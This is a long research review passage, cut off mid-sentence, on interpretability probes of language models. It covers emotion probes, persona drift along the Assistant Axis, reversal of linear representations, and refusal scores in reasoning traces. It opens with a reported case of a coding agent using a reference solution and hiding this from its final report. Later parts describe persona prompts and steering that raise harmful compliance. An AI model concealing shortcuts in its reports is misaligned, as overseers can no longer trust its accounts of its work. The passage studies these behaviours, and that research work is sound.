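Anthropic later applied emotion probes to different transcripts, from Mythos 5, and paired them with a tool that describes activations in words instead of with SAE features. A probe for "feeling bored" picked out a run in which a coding agent found the reference solution to its task, used it, and left this out of its final report. Where the model justified its choice, the verbal tool described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. So an emotion score can be high in a transcript that involves concealment. But boredom has no obvious connection with hiding a shortcut, and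 the researchers had not expected this probe to find it.

Another probe, for "feeling resigned", picked out a long session in which the model eventually decided to stop. The second tool repeatedly described tiredness. The model's text never mentioned tiredness, which makes this a clearer case than the "desperate" comments in the broken-tool transcript. It is still weak evidence that fatigue made the model stop, because the tool can invent details and people would call a long session with diminishing returns tiring.

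The emotion scores for Mythos 5 also followed the wording closely in places. Anthropic averaged the scores over each sentence of the model's interview answers. The 5% of sentences with the highest sadness scores were mostly statements that the model would not remember the conversation. Such statements were 8.5 times as common in this group as in the answers overall. The welfare assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no separate section on emotion probes.

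The Mythos 5 cases can't replace the test that Peiris proposed, because the researchers found them by looking for high probe scores. That search would have missed a transcript in which the model hid something while every emotion score stayed flat. To find out how often this happens, the researchers would have to start with known cases of concealment and then compute the emotion scores.

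## Slow drift along the Assistant Axis in long conversations

The emotion curves for Claude each cover a single task. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) plotted a score over whole conversations, with one point per reply. The score measures how closely a model's activations resemble those of its default persona, the helpful AI assistant. It falls over the conversation when users talk about emotional troubles or the model's own nature. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, but a score can also fall for reasons unrelated to persona.

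### From 275 characters to one direction

Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and pirates. Five role instructions and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per character. A second model judged which answers were fully in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of those answers to get one vector per character. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is a difference of means:

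a = μ(default Assistant) − mean of the character vectors

A falling score means the activations are moving towards the average character. The score can't be used to identify a particular character, because an angel and a demon score about the same.

At the middle layer of each model, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the direction along which the character vectors vary most, so it is not an arbitrary contrast.

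Lu and colleagues average the activations over each reply's tokens and project the result onto the axis. Each average covers a separate set of tokens, so the averaging doesn't create the waves that overlapping smoothing windows can produce from noise.

### Which conversations drift

Another language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. In conversations about coding and writing, the score drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, it ended much lower. All three models tested showed this pattern, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

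Each point on these curves averages the conversations that lasted at least that long, so the average can shift as shorter conversations drop out. Suppose half of the conversations score a constant 20 and end after turn 5, while the other half score a constant 10 and continue. The average falls from 15 to 10 after turn 5, although no conversation's score changed. Plotting only the conversations that reached the last turn would rule this out.

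Lu and colleagues also tested how well the user's latest message predicts the score. They converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are vectors that summarise meaning, and fitted a linear model. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's score, but only 10% of the variance in the change in score from the previous reply.

The 10% may look like a sign that the score depends on its own history, but a score with no memory would behave in much the same way. Suppose the score depends only on the latest message plus independent noise, and the message accounts for 65% of its variance. If the effects of successive messages correlate at ρ, the message accounts for this share of the variance in the change:

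(1 − ρ)² × 0.65 / (2 × (1 − 0.65ρ))

At ρ = 0.5, the share is 12%. The score may therefore be nearly as local as the emotion scores in Claude, which mostly follow the current phrase. If so, a long slope would mean the user's messages had gradually changed. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the score high. The score fell when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on itself, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

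### What a floor under the score changed

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the projection, a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h + max(τ − h · v, 0) v

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the floor. With a floor of 5, an activation with a projection of 3 has 2v added to it, and one with a projection of 7 is unchanged. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of default and in-character answers, which is close to the Assistant's average projection.

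The main test used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping eight layers in Qwen or 16 in Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor based on results from these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

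They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, keeping the user's messages fixed. In one, a distressed user grew attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama encouraged this. When its activations along the axis were capped, Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. Activations along the axis evidently affect what these models do. But the cap applied to every token, as did the steering of Mythos Preview, so the replay doesn't isolate the effect of the late, low part of the curve.

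Another experiment measured how well natural scores predict harm. The first turn gave Qwen a role and a harmless question, and the second asked for something harmful. The first reply's score correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, so it explained 15% to 27% of the variance. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely preceded harm. Further from that end, the role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel at a similar score.

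### Four explanations of a slope

A sloping curve has at least four possible explanations, and several may be true at once:

- **Persona:** the model has moved away from its default character.
- **Topic:** the conversation has turned to subjects or styles that score lower, whoever is speaking.
- **Position:** the average activation shifts as the text gets longer.
- **Meaning:** the direction no longer measures what it measured at the start.

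The capping results suggest that the drift reflects a change of persona, while the strong influence of the latest message suggests a change of topic. In one replayed conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and the score dropped. Ordinary how-to questions then brought it back to the normal range, although the instruction was still in the context. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but now it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs. The score seems to have tracked a real change in Qwen's willingness to help with unethical requests. But the passport request was also new, and Qwen might have refused it half the time at the start too. Asking the same question at both points would show whether its willingness had changed.

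*ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models from 10 organisations through long coding sessions and found behavioural evidence of substantial persona drift in some of them, mostly in how they presented themselves and in their tone. So the flat coding curves of Lu and colleagues, which cover at most 15 turns of three older models, may not extend to longer sessions. In *ContextEcho*, inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the models' usual manner, but it had a similar effect on models that had hardly drifted. It therefore probably acts as a general reset and doesn't reveal what had changed.

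The type of text can also move the score. *Many Are My Names* found SAE features in Gemma that were almost inactive when the model answered as the Assistant. Their mean activation share was 76% in stories and 19% in role-play. Steering with them moved the activations along an axis between Assistant and role-play, so the features that separate Assistant answers from stories may also partly separate them from role-play. If the replies in a philosophical conversation become poetic, the score may fall because they read like fiction. Scoring stories that the model writes on request, while otherwise behaving normally, would measure this effect.

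A model's position on the Assistant Axis also depends on the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. With no role instruction, the model's default state was above the English floor in English and below it in the other 30 languages, generally further below for languages with less text on the web (a correlation of 0.83). Switching from English to Swahili could therefore cause a steep fall in the score without any role-play.

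That fall could arise because the English axis measures Swahili poorly. The Swahili axis has a cosine similarity of just 0.378 with the English one, compared with 0.911 for Spanish. But the fall could also reflect a weaker Assistant persona, which would fit earlier findings that models comply with more harmful requests in languages with little training data. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. So the English axis still captures much of what matters in other languages, even though its zero point and floor don't carry over.

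### How position moves the activations

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

h = μ + posₜ + ctx꜀ + resid꜀,ₜ

μ is the average over all texts and positions. posₜ is what the average at position t adds to μ, ctx꜀ is what the average over text c adds, and the last term is whatever remains. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) makes a similar split into a positional and a semantic part. Projecting each part onto a concept vector v splits the score in the same way, so posₜ · v is the part of a curve that we would expect at position t in any text.

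The size of the positional part depends on the model. Song and Zhong found that its ratio to the size of the centred activations was 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text but between 0.07 and 0.21 for Llama 2. In GPT-2, the positional and context parts were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.05. In Llama 2, the mean cosine was 0.19 to 0.32, so removing the positional part there may also remove some content.

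Other statistics change with position too. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rises steadily through a text, and that the correlation between activations a fixed distance apart depends on where in the text they are. The rising number of dimensions means that a z-score based on the start of a conversation may be unsuitable for the end, although the rise doesn't by itself move the average along any one direction.

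Lubana and colleagues also found that up to 80% of the variance of an activation lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. In a model with 2,304 numbers per token, such as Gemma 2 2B, 500 random directions would capture only about 22%. Because activations share so much with earlier ones, 15 successive points on a drift curve are much weaker evidence of a trend than 15 independent measurements.

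Extra text can move activations even if it has nothing to do with the task. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B optimised prompts for classifying toxic comments and used padding of the same length as a placebo. Both shifted the activations, largely in one common direction at early layers. At layer 6, the average shift made up 95% of the squared movement with padding and 96% to 98% with the optimised prompts. Padding also made probes trained on the original prompt less accurate.

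Aleksandrov and colleagues then added the average shift from the useful prompts to the unadapted model. This recovered about 2% of the improvement, no more than a random direction of the same length. Copying each example's own shift worked far better, closing 83% to 92% of the gap between the next-token predictions of two adapted versions. So a drift that all texts share can be large and still contribute little to the output. However, padding did lower performance on the task, so extra context can be harmful.

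Position in the conversation is unlikely to explain most of the drift that Lu and colleagues found, because coding and therapy conversations differed at the same turn. To confirm this, the researchers would also need to compare the conversations at the same token position, since 10 turns of coding and 10 turns of therapy may differ greatly in length.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

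A slope is harder to interpret if the direction itself changes meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear probe to tell true from false answers to general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. At different points in a conversation they appended a question with each possible answer, scored the "Yes" or "No" token, and computed a margin:

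margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −3, that question adds 6 to the total. A negative total means the probe now ranks false answers above true ones.

In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day, and two example questions with reversed answers followed. The margin became negative, as did the equivalent margin for an ethics probe. The probes might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to recognise true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

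They then replayed two scripted conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model comes to describe itself as a god with knowledge of chakras. For general facts, the margin stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it reversed. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
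|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

A conversation that Gemma itself wrote had a similar effect, so the reversal didn't depend on a script from elsewhere. A 12-billion-parameter version changed somewhat less, and a 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts to the role it is playing. When two speakers argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, even though the model had supposedly written them. When the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved partly back. A lasting change in what the model represents as true would probably not reverse so quickly.

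Steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction just before the answer, and steering along it normally pushed the model towards "Yes". It worked as usual after the consciousness conversation but pushed the model towards "No" after the chakras conversation, so one successful test in a long context doesn't guarantee the same effect in another. These tests also aren't evidence that the factuality scores influence answers, because the researchers measured those scores after the answer was in the text.

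### A preference probe that follows the persona

A direction can also keep its meaning when the persona changes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, then used the choices to calculate how much each model favoured each task. A linear probe trained on the default Assistant's activations predicted these values for new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

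They then applied the probe to other personas without retraining it. An evil persona's preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. Instead, its predictions correlated with the evil persona's preferences at 0.24. In Gemma, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones under the Assistant and 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, given the same text, still scored harmful tasks below harmless ones under the evil persona, so the text alone doesn't easily explain the reversal.

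Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma by adding this direction to the tokens that described one task and subtracting it from the tokens that described the other. Averaged over six personas, the probability of choosing a given task rose from about 5% to 95% between the two steering extremes. The direction therefore affects choices under all six personas.

The ICML abstract for *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the full paper says only that some preference information transfers. The more cautious wording fits the evil persona better, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

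Whether a direction has "changed meaning" depends partly on its label. The direction Gilg and colleagues found kept its meaning under the evil persona if labelled "what the current persona prefers", but would have appeared to reverse if labelled "harmlessness". Lampinen's factuality direction may similarly have tracked what is true according to the current role all along. Neither study tested the Assistant Axis, so a given score on it may mean something different at turn 15 than at turn 1.

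### Scoring the same sentence at turns 1, 10 and 30

A researcher can separate some of these explanations by scoring fixed words at different points in the conversation. At turns 1, 10 and 30, they make a copy of the conversation, append a test sentence to the model's reply, such as "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level", and average the score over its tokens. They then discard the copy, so the sentence can't affect later turns. As a control, they do the same in a coding conversation with the same number of tokens before each test. The numbers here are invented:

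| Text scored | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Turn 30 | Change by turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 20 | 14 | 8 | −12 |
| Test sentence in this conversation | 18 | 15 | 13 | −5 |
| Test sentence in the coding conversation | 18 | 16 | 15 | −3 |

The words of the test sentence never change, so the fall of 5 in its score must come from the preceding text. Subtracting the change in its score from the observed drift leaves −12 − (−5) = −7 at turn 30 and −6 − (−3) = −3 at turn 10. This remainder depends on what the replies contain. It may reflect a new topic or a new persona that writes different replies.

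The subtraction can also remove real drift, because a lasting change of persona would lower the test sentence's score too. The coding conversation helps because its fall of 3 estimates the effect of length alone, which leaves a corrected drift of −9. Of this, −2 is specific to the conversation's earlier content and persists even on fixed words, as we would expect from a change of persona, though a lingering topic could have the same effect.

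One test sentence is not enough to establish a difference of 2, so the researcher should average over many test sentences, as with the pairs of party stories, and repeat the test in other conversations.

Appending the sentence to an existing reply is better than asking a new question. Lu and colleagues found that practical questions move the score back towards the Assistant, so asking about the boiling point of water might undo the drift the researcher wants to measure.

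Scoring two test sentences at different turns can show whether the axis still means the same thing. Suppose "I am an AI language model" scores 20 at turn 1 and "I was born in a fishing village" scores 5. If they score 15 and 0 at turn 30, both have shifted by the same amount and the axis still separates them. If they score 11 and 10, the axis hardly distinguishes the Assistant from a character any more, and a low score at that point is weak evidence about persona. If the second sentence scores higher than the first, the direction has reversed, and subtracting a baseline can't correct the curve.

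## Peaks at "Wait" and other turning points in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before revisiting an earlier step, and some score curves peak at these words. The final answer is usually either right or wrong, so a researcher can restart the model repeatedly from any point in the trace and count how often it reaches each answer. Comparing the counts from different points shows where the outcome changed, and this doesn't require a concept vector.

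### Peaks of information about the answer

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, compared the activation behind each token of a trace with the model's activation for the correct answer, both from the last layer. They wanted the mutual information between the two, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Since this is hard to compute for vectors with thousands of numbers, they estimated it with a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC:

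HSIC = tr(K C L C) / (n − 1)²

The formula takes n pairs of observations. K lists how similar the first members of the pairs are to one another, L does the same for the second members, C subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is high if pairs with similar first members also have similar second members.

But a single problem has only one correct answer, and the paper doesn't explain what the n pairs are in a curve for one problem. If they are the coordinates of the two vectors, a high value means the two lists of numbers follow a similar pattern. That would be a much weaker result than being able to tell the correct answer from the activation.

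Qian and colleagues count a value as a peak if it is above Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the trace's lower and upper quartiles. Traces were about 500 tokens long on average, and the six reasoning models averaged between 2.6 and 24.5 peaks per trace. In normally distributed noise, 0.35% of values would pass this threshold, or about 1.8 in a trace of 508 tokens. The average of 2.6 peaks in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is therefore not much above the level expected from noise, while the 24.5 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is far above it.

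Qian and colleagues identified the word at each peak by passing the activation through the model's output layer and taking the most probable next token. A peak at "Wait" is therefore one position before the word, in the activation used to predict it, which is early enough to influence whether the model outputs it.

Common words at the peaks included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Qian and colleagues suggest that the model has especially rich information about the answer when it is about to reflect or draw a conclusion. They also prove a bound on the probability of a wrong answer:

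P(error) ≤ ½ [H(y) − Σₜ I(y; hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)]

H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer, and each term in the sum is the information that one activation adds to what the earlier ones contain. But the curve shows the information in each activation on its own. If 10 activations contain the same clue, all 10 may peak even though only the first adds to the sum, so more peaks don't necessarily mean fewer errors.

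The peaks may also occur simply because a new sentence or clause is starting. They often fell on "The", "To", "Let" and "and" as well, and many of these words appear in that position. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that activations tend to change direction at routine connectives such as "and" and "that", which open a new part of a sentence. If the activation for the correct answer comes from the end of a text, where a new sentence could begin, it may resemble the activations before any sentence opener.

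A simple control would be to recompute the curve with the answer to a different problem. If the peaks stayed in the same places, they would depend little on the correct answer. Qian and colleagues don't report this control. They found smaller peaks in the models from which five of the reasoning models were trained, but the difference was sometimes slight. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair, the average peak was 2.60 interquartile ranges from the median after reasoning training and 2.55 before it.

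### Forbidding the word

Qian and colleagues then tested whether the peak words affect accuracy. When they set the probability of some of these words to zero throughout generation, accuracy on maths benchmarks fell considerably. Blocking the same number of other words made little difference.

This comparison may be unfair because "So" and "Let" are very common in maths solutions, while a word picked at random from the vocabulary, such as "giraffe", might never come up. Forbidding a word that never comes up would change nothing. Qian and colleagues don't mention matching the two groups for frequency.

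The ban also leaves the first peak unchanged, because the activation when the model is first about to write "Wait" is the same with or without the ban. The experiment tests whether the model needs to be able to write these words, not whether the information in the activation matters or which "Wait" in a trace was important. Testing those would require keeping the word and changing only the activation.

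Even the effect of the word is hard to isolate, because the model can use a substitute. When Qian and colleagues forbade "Wait", the model sometimes wrote "But wait". As they forbade more words, accuracy occasionally rose before falling further, and they think such substitutes may be the reason.

In another experiment, they changed the model's activations by running them through the same layer a second time whenever the model wrote one of the peak words. This raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, by a relative 20%, which could mean solving 12 problems instead of 10. They compared the method only with the unmodified model, so the same extra processing at other words might help just as much.

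Experiments can also insert words instead of forbidding them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) added tags stating low or high confidence to the reasoning of four models. In all four, low-confidence tags led to more corrections than high-confidence tags. The tags had the same format, so their meaning must have made the difference. When the prompt also told the models to re-examine any step with a stated confidence below 50%, low-confidence tags led to corrections in 9.4% to 38.5% of runs, compared with 3.0% to 21.4% when the models were restarted from the same point with no tag or instruction. An expression of doubt can evidently redirect a model even if the model didn't generate it.

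### The backtracking direction

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for activations that lead a model to backtrack, that is, to drop one line of reasoning and try another. They generated traces for 300 prompts with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which the model backtracked. They averaged the activations at a fixed distance from the start of these sentences and subtracted an average over all the traces.

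At layer 10, the most effective steering vectors came from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They produced more backtracking words than vectors taken from the start of the backtracking.

Ward and colleagues also ran the traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that the reasoning model was trained from, and computed a second vector from its activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack. Reasoning training seems to have taught the model to respond differently to a direction that already existed. The two models could therefore produce similar score curves for the same trace, even though the direction leads to backtracking in only one of them.

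When Ward and colleagues passed the base model's vector through the output layer, it did not noticeably favour "wait" or "but", so it must cause backtracking through its effect on later layers. The vector had a much larger effect than several controls, including vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, although random noise also noticeably increased the use of "Wait".

If the relevant activation comes 8 to 13 tokens before "Wait", a researcher who looks only at that word will miss it, and the peak there may just reflect the word itself. But the experiment doesn't show that the model decides to backtrack that early, because Ward and colleagues added the vector throughout generation, not just at those earlier tokens. The vector may instead capture the model's response to a mistake or doubtful claim in the previous sentence.

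The direction is a poor detector of backtracking. In a trace about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, its score was positive at many tokens where the model carried on as before. In other places, the model backtracked without a high score. Backtracking is also rare, occurring in fewer than 2% of sentences on average, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose that a high score comes before 80% of backtracking sentences and 30% of the others. If 2% of sentences backtrack, the probability that one follows a high score is

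(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 5%

Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several triggers, partly because steering with it works at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which is only a rough guide. GPT-4o classified 63% of sentences containing the keyword as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the highest steering strength they checked. When they read such sentences, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. Some of the measured increase may therefore come from extra uses of "wait" without a change of approach.

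### Resampling the rest of the text

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for turning points without using activations. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then went back to each token of the answer. For every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to 10 per position, they had the model finish the text 30 times. This gave a curve of how likely each final answer was at each point in the text. They call a token a forking token if changing it leads to a very different outcome.

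One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara". After that, the model almost always gave that wrong answer. In a maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened an unnecessary parenthesis. Someone who looked for turning points only at words like "Wait" would miss forks like these.

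A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a task about joining the last letters of names, but in none of the answers about coin flips. The other five tasks fell in between. Small risks also add up over a text. If each of 150 tokens has a 1% chance of sending the model down a different path, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 22%. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that this chance averaged between 13% and 33% for each of their seven tasks.

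The method uses about a million tokens per question. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to much longer traces by restarting the model at each sentence instead of each token. They studied 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 10 hard maths problems, with 100 continuations per sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If the continuations are about as long as the text they replace, each trace requires roughly 30 million tokens.

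Bogdan and colleagues also tried interrupting the model and making it answer immediately, which takes less compute. Calculations had the largest effect on these forced answers. When the model could finish its reasoning, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had a larger effect than calculations. An earlier plan can make the calculation that supplies the answer almost inevitable.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's initial reasoning led towards 20, since each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the first binary digit is a zero and isn't counted. Accuracy in the resampled continuations declined over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the turning point,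 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

### An example with 100 samples

Suppose a model finishes a trace 100 times from just before "Wait" and reaches answer A 40 times. From just after "Wait", it reaches A 85 times out of 100. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.061

The 95% confidence interval is 45 ± 12 points, or about 33 to 57. With only 10 samples on each side, it would be about 7 to 83.

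A researcher who searches a whole trace for jumps has to allow for those that arise by chance. If the true probability stayed at 40% throughout a 500-token trace and each estimate used 100 samples, the largest difference between neighbouring estimates would typically be around 22 percentage points. A jump of 45 percentage points would still stand out.

The 45 points also understate the effect of writing "Wait" instead of something else, because the model may write "Wait" in some of the samples from before it. The probability of A before a token is the average of its probabilities after every possible token w:

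P(A before) = Σ_w P(w) × P(A after w)

If "Wait" has a 30% probability at this point, the probability of A after the other words is (0.40 − 0.30 × 0.85) / 0.70 ≈ 21%. "Wait" therefore raises the probability of A by 64 percentage points compared with the alternatives. Bogdan and colleagues handle this problem by comparing a sentence only with replacements that differ from it in meaning.

The same formula limits how far the outcome curve can jump. If the model was 99% likely to write "Wait", the probability of A can change by at most one percentage point when it writes the word. The correction that follows may be essential, but the outcome probability changed earlier, when "Wait" became likely. Resampling is consistent here with Ward and colleagues' view that looking at the visible word may be too late.

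### Score peaks and changes in outcome

A concept-score curve describes the activations in one trace, while an outcome curve describes how the text so far affects what the model goes on to do. The next table uses invented numbers for three tokens. Only the first token is a turning point on both curves.

| Token | Probability that the model writes it | "Doubt" score | Answer A before the token | Answer A after it |
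|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "Wait" | 30% | 4 | 40% | 85% |
| Second "Wait" | 99% | 5 | 85% | 85% |
| Open parenthesis | 30% | 0 | 85% | 60% |

There doesn't seem to be a published study that plots an ordinary concept score, such as desperation, token by token against resampled outcomes for the same trace. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, come closest. They restarted four reasoning models after every sentence and measured how often each went on to show a behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request or siding with a user who was in the wrong. They then trained linear probes on the activations at the ends of sentences, in two ways:

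- **Prediction probes** learned from sentences throughout the response, each labelled with the resampled probability of the behaviour.
- **Detection probes** learned only from the final answer, where the behaviour was already present or absent in the text.

Prediction probes correctly judged whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. Detection probes did much worse early in the reasoning and caught up only near the final answer. This matters for most of the curves described so far, because researchers usually build concept vectors from finished text that shows the concept. Such a vector may detect deception or refusal well once it has begun, but be of little use for finding the moment that made the behaviour likely.

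Each label came from only 10 continuations, so even a perfect probe would appear to make errors. When the true probability is 50%, the proportion in 10 samples is off by 12 points on average. The probes' average error on the three behaviours without multiple-choice answers was typically 10 to 20 points, so part of that error may come from noise in the labels.

The small samples are a bigger problem for individual turning points. In one example, the model complied with a request in 70% of continuations when its reasoning opened with "Okay" and in 40% when it opened with "Alright". Kortukov and colleagues present this as a large effect of a minor difference in wording. With 10 continuations per opening, the 95% confidence interval for the 30-point difference runs from about −12 to 72 points, so there may be no effect.

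They also had the model generate several versions of each sentence and used a prediction probe to select the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 70% to 90% or lowered it to 29%. The probes can therefore identify sentences that lead to different outcomes. But the method doesn't edit the activations directly, so it doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

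Bogdan and colleagues made a related comparison using attention instead of concept scores. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and the sentences they attended to most tended to have more influence on later ones, as measured by resampling. The rank correlation averaged only 0.22. But two direct measures of influence, resampling a sentence and blocking all attention to it, also agreed weakly, with a correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The low correlation for attention therefore doesn't necessarily make it uninformative.

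A score can peak without a change in outcome for several reasons. The outcome may already be settled, or the model may have been almost certain to write the token at the peak. Different continuations may lead to the same answer, for example if the model would have corrected its mistake a few sentences later. The score may only reflect the wording, as when a model writes "Wait, let me double-check" and then confirms its earlier answer. The final answer is also a coarse measure, so a peak could affect the tone or length of the reasoning without changing it.

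A choice can change the answer without changing a concept score, because a concept vector covers only one concept. The choice between "Mia" and "Robin" decides the answer, but there is no reason for it to change a desperation or deception score. Just before a fork, the model has a single set of activations, and a random draw from its next-token probabilities selects the branch. Scores computed up to that point are therefore the same for both branches and can at best show how likely each one is.

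The shape of a curve can help predict whether an answer is correct, even if no single point on the curve determines it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* summarised how uncertainty changed over a trace, using features such as the slope. The best AUROC was 0.807, meaning that a randomly chosen correct trace ranked above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 81% of the time. This doesn't show that the uncertainty caused the errors, because a hard problem could produce both an unusual curve and a wrong answer.

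*U-Space* (2026) plots several kinds of uncertainty token by token and tests their influence by steering. In one test, adding a direction for ambiguity at selected tokens during reasoning made the model less confident about the passage containing those tokens. Steering only selected tokens is closer to testing a peak than steering every token is.

The effect of such a change probably depends on how uncertain the model's answer still is. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found that models were easier to steer at tokens where they were more uncertain. Two equally high peaks could therefore have very different effects.

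## The fall in refusal score at the end of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models sometimes help with harmful requests. To find out where refusal fails, Yin, Leong and colleagues plotted a refusal score over the reasoning traces of such models in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025). The score rises gradually, stays high during the reasoning, and drops sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff. In their view, the model intends to refuse throughout its reasoning, and a small set of attention heads suppresses that intention at the end.

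### A probe trained on one token

The refusal score is the output of a logistic probe, so it lies between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples of two kinds:

- **Refused:** harmful requests from a dataset called AdvBench, where the response contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" in its first 32 tokens.
- **Answered:** harmless requests from a dataset called UltraChat, with helpful answers.

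Each example included the request, the reasoning trace and the template that ends the thinking. The template is a closing marker with line breaks around it, and it hardly varies between traces. The probe was trained only on the last layer's activation at the template's final token, which the model uses to choose the first token of its answer. It classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

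They then scored every token from the start of the request to the end of the template. They studied 10 models, five trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and five trained on the traces of a stronger model. The fall appears in models that did badly on safety tests, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In models that usually refuse, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the score falls only a little or rises at the end.

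The paper plots the fall but doesn't state its size. In a later experiment, removing some attention heads more than doubled the final score. Since the score can't exceed 1, it must have averaged less than 0.5 before the removal, low enough for the probe to predict that the model would answer rather than refuse.

### Could the template cause the fall?

If activations at line breaks and closing markers simply point away from refusal, the score would fall at the template whatever came before. Yin and colleagues note that harmless requests end with the same template and show no fall. But harmless requests have little room to fall, because the probe learned to give them low scores. Suppose the template lowers the probe's raw score, w · h + b, by 4 in every trace:

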